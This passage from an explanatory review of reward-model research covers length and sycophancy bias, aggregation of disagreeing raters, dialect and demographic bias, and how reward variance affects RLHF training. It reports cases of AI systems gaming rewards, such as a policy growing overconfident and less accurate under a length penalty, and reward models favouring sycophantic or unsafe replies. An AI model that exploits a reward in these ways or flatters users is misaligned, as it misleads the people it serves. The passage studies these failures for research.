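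In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested the fitted-curve method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models ended with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. With best-of-n sampling on maths problems, the correction lowered one model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

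### Editing the model's internal features

In the hidden state h, from which an ordinary reward model computes its score w · h, Fein and colleagues look for a direction that corresponds to length. They average h over wordy correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from every response:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

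The corrected score is

w · h′ = w · h − (p · h)(w · p)

This is also a subtraction, but its size depends on how far the model's internal representation points in the "wordy" direction, not on the word count. It can therefore remove a bias for or against wordiness.

The edit narrowed the gaps in the maths test. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit, 69.3% after the length edit, and 70.1% after a similar edit for hedging. The researchers conclude that the edits do not significantly reduce accuracy, but their statistical test only rules out a loss of five points or more, which would be large on this benchmark.

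The same method failed on sycophancy. It couldn't reduce agreement with users who are wrong without also reducing agreement with users who are right or having some other drawback. In the model's internal representation, agreeing with the user seems to overlap with useful information about whether the answer is right.

Shinoda and colleagues identify neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity tracks length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the prompt, and fix each one at its median value. They edit fewer than 2% of the neurons. On RM-Bench, this changed FsfairX's easy and hard scores by less than a point each, and those of a 2-billion-parameter model by less than two points. The method avoids the losses that length corrections cause on easy items, but it removes very little of the bias on this benchmark.

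*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights w and leaves h unchanged. It learns a separate correction for each of several features, such as length, formatting, hedging and sycophancy, and limits the correction's strength so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs falls by no more than a set amount. For each new dataset, it then selects the corrections that matter most without using preference labels. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard items and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. On style-conflict cases taken from Arena votes, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%.

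These gains are large and, on average, bigger than those from two methods that retrain the reward model. But all three tests focus on cases where bias does harm. As the fitted curve showed, a correction can raise accuracy on those cases while lowering it on cases where a reply's style and quality go together. On the Arena cases, the corrected models are still only at chance level.

### Rubrics with adjustable weights

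With an explicit rubric, developers can see what the reward favours before they train on it. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and uses 89 of them in its experiments. A language model scores each response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The researchers fitted the initial weights to rankings that the same model had made using the constitution as a guide.

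The grader scores sycophancy as a separate criterion by comparing the response with new responses to a version of the prompt that leaves out the user's opinion, and checking whether the substance has changed. For one of the three language models, Gemma 3, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. AI produced these rankings, so the positive weight is not a human error, but the same method could reveal such an error in human labels.

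The researchers then made the weight negative, chose the highest-scoring candidate response for each prompt, and trained the language models on those responses. They asked each model to rate the same text from 1 to 5, both after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three models. The gap also shrank, but did not disappear, for written arguments, even though the training used only poems and mathematical solutions.

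Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable as the weights changed, though some of the trained models scored below their untrained versions. Gaebler and colleagues compared their reward's rankings with those of other reward models, and agreement depended on the language model and the task. This is weak evidence of how well a rubric predicts human judgement. The researchers also chose from a fixed set of candidate responses, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy could learn to exploit the rubric during reinforcement learning.

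### When the bias is a legitimate preference

Some apparent biases, such as favouring longer answers, may be reasonable preferences. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a length correction but leaves open whether the right correlation between length and human preference is zero. It notes that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that some users ask for long answers. A reward model that ignored length completely would probably predict these people's judgements less accurately.

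Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate because they neglected the legitimate influence of length. The shift in FsfairX's scores from easy to hard items shows how this can happen. A correction that penalises every extra word as padding will also penalise the words that answer the question.

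Researchers who measure bias have answered this objection in two ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the model with people, so a strong preference for lists does not count as a bias if people share it. Fein and colleagues use correctness as the standard and require only that length not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The first standard suits a developer who wants to predict people's current ratings, but a reward model that favoured confident errors as often as hurried raters do would also meet it.

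For a developer who cares about real quality, or about the rating people would give after careful study, a preference is legitimate if people would keep it given more time and information. They may well keep a taste for lists, since they can see the list and know whether it helps. They probably would not keep a preference for the most confident ibuprofen reply. Researchers could test this directly by having people judge paired responses twice, once quickly and once after checking the facts, but none of these studies did so.

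### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a well-justified correction can have side effects once a policy trains on the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a Skywork reward model and deducted a penalty for length. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
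|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The policy gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions and its tendency to give in to users did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

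Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: the correction removes one way to gain reward, and the policy relies more on another. A simplified version of their mathematics shows how it can happen. Suppose that responses vary in length and confidence, that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation under the starting policy is ρ. Let the reward be

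r = a × length + b × confidence

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β). This raises average confidence by

(b + ρa) / β

If longer answers contain more hedging, ρ is negative and the reward for length reduces confidence. With a = b = β = 1 and ρ = −0.5, average confidence rises by 0.5. If the developers remove the reward for length, so that a = 0, it rises by 1, twice as much, even though the reward model treats confidence the same way as before.

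The result depends on ρ, which describes the starting policy's responses, not those in a benchmark. If ρ were positive, the same correction would make the policy less confident. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that a correction can give identical results on a fixed test set and still lead to a real improvement with one starting policy and a harmful substitution with another. This holds even if the test set includes the true quality of every response.

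The training experiment is less conclusive about the mechanism. Phrases that express doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them even if tone doesn't affect the reward model's score. Stated confidence also rose by only 0.04, which seems too little to explain a 15-point fall in accuracy. The shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped the model find the right fact. The penalty clearly did harm in this setting, but the experiment used only one small model and one reward model, so it can't establish how common such substitution is.

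Some evidence suggests that corrections don't always have this effect. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO against their corrected reward model and found less unnecessary wordiness and sycophancy than with the original reward model. An AI judge rated quality as equal or better. Correcting several features at once may have helped. But they did not separately measure overconfidence, the side effect that Lamparth and colleagues found.

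This gap is common. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that measured enough to rule out substitution. In five, including the work by Bu and colleagues, true quality fell in at least one setting, as the work itself or later research showed. Another twelve report better results from the trained policy but do not track the other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction by best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

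## Whose judgements does the model predict?

Raters often disagree because they want different things from a reply. On the ibuprofen question, one may want the page-long warning and another the short one, and each may be right about what suits them. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, without any information about who gave which label. That score therefore has to combine the raters' preferences, and the training procedure determines how.

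### Three replies and two groups of raters

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three replies, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The developers collect the same number of comparisons for each of the three pairs and pool the results.

| Reply | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
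| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Six raters in ten prefer A to either alternative, but the reward model ranks B first. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each reply's predicted wins add up to its observed wins:

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of raters who prefer reply i to reply j. Raising a reply's score raises every term on the left, so the reply with the largest total must have the highest score. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

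B ranks first because everyone prefers it to C. If the developers had collected only comparisons of A and B, A would have scored higher than B. The order of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies are in the data.

The totals are the same as in the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count whenever labels depend on "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects the label but isn't in the model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed.

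The proof assumes unlimited data, a finite set of responses, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single solution. Real training meets none of the main conditions. Each prompt has a few pairs, often with one label each, and a neural network has to generalise across prompts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as developers collect data. The theorem is best read as describing what the training procedure tends towards.

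B may even be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last, and a committee might well choose B as a compromise. But the developers in this example never decided to favour compromises over majorities, and they can't tell from the score that the reward model has done so.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely report the order A, C, B, the totals become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. A now wins, and B comes last although everyone prefers it to C. Paid contractors probably have little reason to do this, but users who know that their feedback trains a chatbot might.

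### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons don't record how strongly each person prefers one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to score information about the grant lower, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

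Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. The average benefit is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

so the chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to maximise average benefit. The labels show only that 80% of users preferred the other reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only comparisons can always recover the order of average benefits, even with unlimited data. Pooled comparisons do give the right order when disagreement is random noise that is distributed in the same way for every response.

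A model trained by regression on numerical ratings would learn the average rating, provided that people used the scale in the same way. The researchers warn that a small group with extreme preferences could then outweigh everyone else.

### How often raters want different things

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such disagreements in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five, including pairs that its public version omits because raters disagreed too much. The researchers called a pair contested if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater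 who considered it significantly better than the other.

The team then read samples of contested pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
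| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from raters' mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text rather than asking the raters. They also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). A rater might also choose a different answer on another day, and measuring how often that happens would require repeated judgements by the same people.

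Standard reward models hardly distinguish contested pairs from uncontested ones. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings gave the two responses scores 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when they were strongly divided. For the Bradley-Terry models, a randomly chosen contested pair had a smaller gap between scores than a randomly chosen uncontested pair 44% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance, so a small gap was not a sign of disagreement. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority vote did not help.

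Prompted language models were just as decisive. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of clear ones. When raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge chose the compliant reply in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Developers who train on such verdicts would favour some of their raters over others without seeing that the raters had disagreed.

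### Demographic groups and opinions

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested how closely the scores of seven open reward models match the views of different social groups. The sources for its survey questions included OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from US opinion surveys and answers from 60 demographic groups, and PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries gave feedback on chatbots. Each reward model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%, then measured how close these were to the shares of people in each group who gave each answer, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

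The choice of reward model made the largest difference. On PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the models tended to rank groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They agreed most about income groups (0.91) and hardly at all about US citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes were among the worst matched.

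This ranking may partly come from the method. If a reward model's scores for the possible answers are close together, converting them into shares gives a nearly even split, which will most resemble the groups whose members are most divided. A reward model could then match such a group well without favouring its opinions. The test also uses bare survey answers. A person who holds an opinion might still prefer a chatbot that presents several sides, so the results don't show whose ratings of ordinary replies the models predict best.

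Elle also tested for stereotypes by offering each model a stereotyped answer, an answer that went against the stereotype, and a third option, which was either "unknown" or an irrelevant sentence, depending on the test. The models had no common pattern. One never chose "unknown", while another chose it very often. UltraRM was among the most accurate models on the first test but favoured stereotyped sentences on the second, so a good result on one test doesn't rule out a problem on another.

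An easy remedy would be to tell the reward model whose views to consider. Elle tried adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question whose answer named the group. The changes were statistically detectable but very small, with effect sizes of 0.064 to 0.148, and most models matched the groups better without the added text. On the stereotype test, the added text made two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, from models that were already fairly old, and newer ones may respond better to such instructions.

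### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models judge text less accurately when it is in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and responses of 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench into African American Language, then tested 17 reward models on both versions. They assumed that the better response was still better after conversion.

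All 17 models were less accurate on the converted text. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the reply that gave out the number when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored the converted responses lower. The difference was medium to large, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation) of 0.44 to 1.03 in favour of the mainstream versions. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored mainstream replies higher than replies in that dialect, with d between 0.34 and 0.85.

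The result changed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly social media posts, which the models scored without a prompt, so the two tests are not directly comparable. But speakers of the dialect had rated the texts converted by the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have given those texts lower scores for odd spelling as much as for dialect. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a problem than the lower scores, though unnatural text could explain part of the drop too.

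It is also unclear how a fair reward model should treat the dialect of a reply. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language considered a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours replies in standard English could therefore be predicting some of these speakers' preferences correctly, but that would not justify lower accuracy at recognising a safe or helpful answer.

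### Values carried over from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from people who wrote its base model's training text but never rated anything for the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) finds that the base model's preferences can persist after training on human labels.

The researchers tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the prompts were about the best thing and half about the worst. The researchers used a list compiled by psychologists to sort the answers into words of agency, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

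The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43. In both groups, the ten highest-scoring answers included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models and 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

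The ten models also differ in size and training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. When they trained both on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. In runs using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed enough to remove most of it. But a reward model built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the others after that much training.

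The same difference was present in the base models' word probabilities before any reward-model training, which is good evidence that the base model is the source. Two published reward models, again built on Llama and Gemma, still differed widely after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

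One-word answers are a narrow test. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which introduced the approach, scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer. This is certain to find the highest-scoring token, but longer answers soon have too many possible combinations to score them all. The paper also used a search method to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, and the results looked similar to those for single tokens. However, these answers were found by optimisation and are not replies that a chatbot would normally write.

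Preference datasets mostly contain full replies, so the labels do little to determine the scores of isolated words, and the base model's influence is probably strongest on those scores. In a full reply to a question about a career or a family quarrel, accuracy and relevance would also affect the score. The experiments show that the choice of base model can affect a reward model's values, but they don't show that a Llama-based reward model would favour advice to put independence before family. Researchers could test this with pairs of full replies that differ only in their advice.

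### Predicting a spread of ratings

A reward model could predict how much people's evaluations of a response vary, as well as their average. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to output either a mean and a variance or a probability for each of several score levels. They tested both versions on Anthropic's preference data, in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The training data did not indicate which half a pair came from. For the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness pairs alone, 77% after training on the harmlessness pairs alone, and 53% after training on both. The drop shows that the model had detected a conflict in the labels.

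The researchers then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of cases. The version with score levels did so in 32.1% when the researchers used its average score, but in only 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of its predicted range. The score-level version was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks came from using the more cautious score, since the average score did worse than the ordinary model.

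Such caution gives the most critical raters something close to a veto. That is sensible for dangerous requests, but on matters of taste it would favour replies that nobody dislikes much. It also wouldn't reliably protect the students who need a Pell Grant, because the model still learns from comparisons, which don't measure how much those students stand to lose.

Training such a model from single labels is also hard. Zhang and colleagues found that the original mean-and-variance method predicted only 53.3% of the labels in MultiPref. Their version, which uses all the raters' labels for a pair, including ties and the strength of each preference, predicted 66.4%, about the same as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It gave a contested pair a higher disagreement score than an uncontested one 61.5% of the time, where chance is 50%, so a developer who used it to find contested pairs would still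 miss many of them. Their version also needs several labels per pair, which most preference datasets don't have.

### Separate models and stated preferences

Developers could instead train a reward model for each group or person. In the example with three replies, the majority's model would rank A first and the minority's would rank B first, and a chatbot that knew which group a user belonged to could satisfy both groups. But one person provides few labels, and a model for a whole group pools the disagreements among its members. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements, so good results may not hold for real people.

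A single reward model might be enough if users said what they wanted and the model adjusted its scores. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, for example in formality, length and technical detail. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the most suitable of the four. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which should not change the ranking.

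| Reward model | Right on pairs | Right choice out of four | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (Qwen3) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, prompted to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

Of the 24 reward models tested, the Skywork model was the most accurate at choosing between two responses, and the prompted Qwen3 model at choosing among four. Even these two chose the wrong response out of four about half the time, although the prompt indicated what the user wanted. The large prompted models were about as accurate as the much smaller Skywork model, but their rankings changed far more often when the wording did.

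Language models wrote the prompts and responses in this test, and a response counts as correct because the prompt was written to suit it, not because a person preferred it. Zhou and Li manually checked 20% of the sets, but real users might like a different response or state their wishes less clearly. The benchmark is therefore closer to a test of following style instructions than of predicting what different people prefer. It also leaves out disagreements about values, which users are less likely to state in a request.

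### Choosing how to combine preferences

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a public chatbot should answer a certain kind of dangerous question. For these decisions, developers need a rule for combining people's preferences, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of training on preferences already contains one. Developers could choose the rule openly instead of accepting the Borda count by default.

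In the three-reply example, a rule that picks whichever reply beats every other in a direct vote would choose A. A rule that excludes any reply someone ranked last would choose B. A rule that maximises the average rating would choose A if the majority felt strongly, and B if the minority did. But a direct vote may produce no winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle. The second rule requires a record of which labels came from the same person, and pooled datasets usually lack this. The third works only if a given rating means the same thing from one person to the next.

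None of these rules determines whose judgements are collected. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, and combining the labels differently would still have represented only those 40 people. Developers could recruit a broader group or give more weight to people the sample underrepresents, as opinion pollsters do. They would then have to decide whether a medical question, for example, should go to a representative sample of the public or to people who know the answer.

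## Does a more accurate reward model train a better system?

Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on a fixed test, because training a policy with each one takes far more computation. Malik and colleagues took about eight minutes to run an average 8-billion-parameter reward model through RewardBench 2, but each of their reinforcement-learning runs took two days on 16 processors. The quick test is useful only if reward models that do better on it also train better policies. They sometimes do, depending on how the developer uses the scores and which policy is being trained.

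### What accuracy leaves out

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, though in reinforcement learning that gap determines how strongly training favours one response over another. Accuracy is also measured on responses chosen by the people who built the test, while reinforcement learning uses responses generated by the policy being trained.

Suppose a policy gives one of two responses to a prompt, each half the time, and the first is better. One reward model scores them 1.00 and 0.99, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both order the pair correctly, so both are 100% accurate. Let p be the probability of the better response. The policy sets p = σ(z), where z is a number that training can change. The gradient, which is the rate at which the average reward rises as z increases, is

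p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

This is 0.25 for the second reward model and 0.0025 for the first. With the same step size, and ignoring the KL penalty, the policy takes 100 times as long to learn the same preference from the first reward model as from the second.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best attainable policy gives the better response with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/β). If β is 0.05, this probability is 55% with the first reward model and almost exactly 100% with the second. A policy trained on the first model's scores would still give the worse response 45% of the time, however long the developers trained it.

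### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It centres on reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's responses to one prompt. In the example, this variance is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)², which is 0.25 for one reward model and 0.000025 for the other.

Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts when training starts. The first theorem puts a lower limit on the time that the policy needs to raise its average reward by a given amount. As V shrinks, this limit grows in proportion to

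V^(−1/3)

The limit applies to both the reward model's own scores and the true quality of the responses. In the example, it is about 21.5 times higher for the first reward model, but training is actually 100 times slower, so training can be much slower than the theorem guarantees. The proof also shows that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly, because a small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove the limit.

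The theorem assumes that the policy turns internal scores into probabilities as language models do, and that rewards lie within a fixed range. It also assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can train it arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can train it quickly. Suppose the short warning is the best of the four ibuprofen replies. A reward model that scores it 1 and the other three near 0, in reverse order, gets only three of the six pairs right but still moves the policy quickly towards the best reply. With n possible replies, a reward model like this gets 2/n of the pairs right, which is close to zero when n is large.

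This proof uses a simplified "tabular" policy, in which training can adjust the probability of each response separately, and it shows only that such reward models exist. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training, and that at almost any level of accuracy some work well and others don't. A third theorem, also for tabular policies, shows that the same reward model can be better for one starting policy and worse for another, because the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to produce.

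None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response available.

### Does rescaling the rewards solve the problem?

In the two-response example, multiplying the first reward model's scores by 100 makes its gap equal to the second model's. The original form of GRPO does something similar automatically by dividing each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Developers can therefore avoid the problem in this example.

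Putting reward models on a common overall scale does not ensure that they separate the policy's responses equally well, though. Suppose both reward models also give a score of −1 to gibberish that the policy almost never writes. Their scores now cover the same range, but the first model still barely separates the two responses that the policy writes. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so the differences in variance they report come from how far apart each model scores the policy's responses, not from overall scale.

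Stretching the gaps separately for each prompt would deal with that case, but a gap of 0.01 may be smaller than the reward model's typical error, and stretching it enlarges the error by the same factor. Similarly, Razin and colleagues point out that when variance is low, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from a few samples, and larger rewards amplify that noise. Rescaling did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments. They leave open whether rescaling would help if combined with more samples per prompt, and whether developers could train reward models to leave wider gaps.

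The theorem is still a reason for caution about fixed tests. Training speed depends on how well a reward model separates the responses of the policy being trained, which accuracy on other responses doesn't measure. It takes experiments to find out how much this matters in practice, with training methods that normalise rewards.

### Six reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with six reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for true quality and supplied all the labels. Five of the six were trained on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses from a public dataset. The researchers made the sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

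| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the rise in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. However, policies trained with accurate reward models generally reached a given quality with a smaller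 KL divergence from the starting policy.

The negative correlations are largely due to the sixth reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. It does suggest that accuracy on responses from other sources is a poor guide. The reward model with the highest ordinary test accuracy, 76.2%, was the least accurate of the five on the policy's responses.

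High variance is not enough to train a better system either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies. The reward model with the lowest score on the original RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned. But the policies' true quality did not rise to match, because the reward model was inaccurate. No single reward model was best for all the policies.

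### The RewardBench 2 experiments

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark predict results in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n sampling, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average test results of the responses they selected.

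This is good evidence that accuracy matters for best-of-n sampling, though the conditions were favourable. The 113 reward models ranged from very poor to very good, which tends to raise a correlation. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies often got most of their 16 responses right, so the choice of reward model made less difference.

For the second test, the team trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning method used to train InstructGPT. They measured the policy's average score on nine tests of skill, which was 54.1 before training. The two columns of results below are averages over different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

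| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

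Very bad reward models trained bad policies. But among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points with no visible effect on the policy. The best policy result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. The method may explain part of this levelling off, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which hides some of the differences between the reward models.

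The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet one of them raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. "Different lineage" here means that these reward models started from Meta's instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, while the policy was Tulu's fine-tuned version of the same underlying model. The two reward models in the third row shared the policy's lineage but were trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO, and also did worse than the first nine.

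Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks, including the human-preference part of PPE. There, the three reward models from a different lineage did as well as the best of the first nine. The drop could occur because the mismatched reward models separate the policy's responses poorly, but benchmark scores alone can't confirm that. Five mismatched reward models and one policy are also too few to show that shared lineage is a general requirement.

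### Human votes as the outcome

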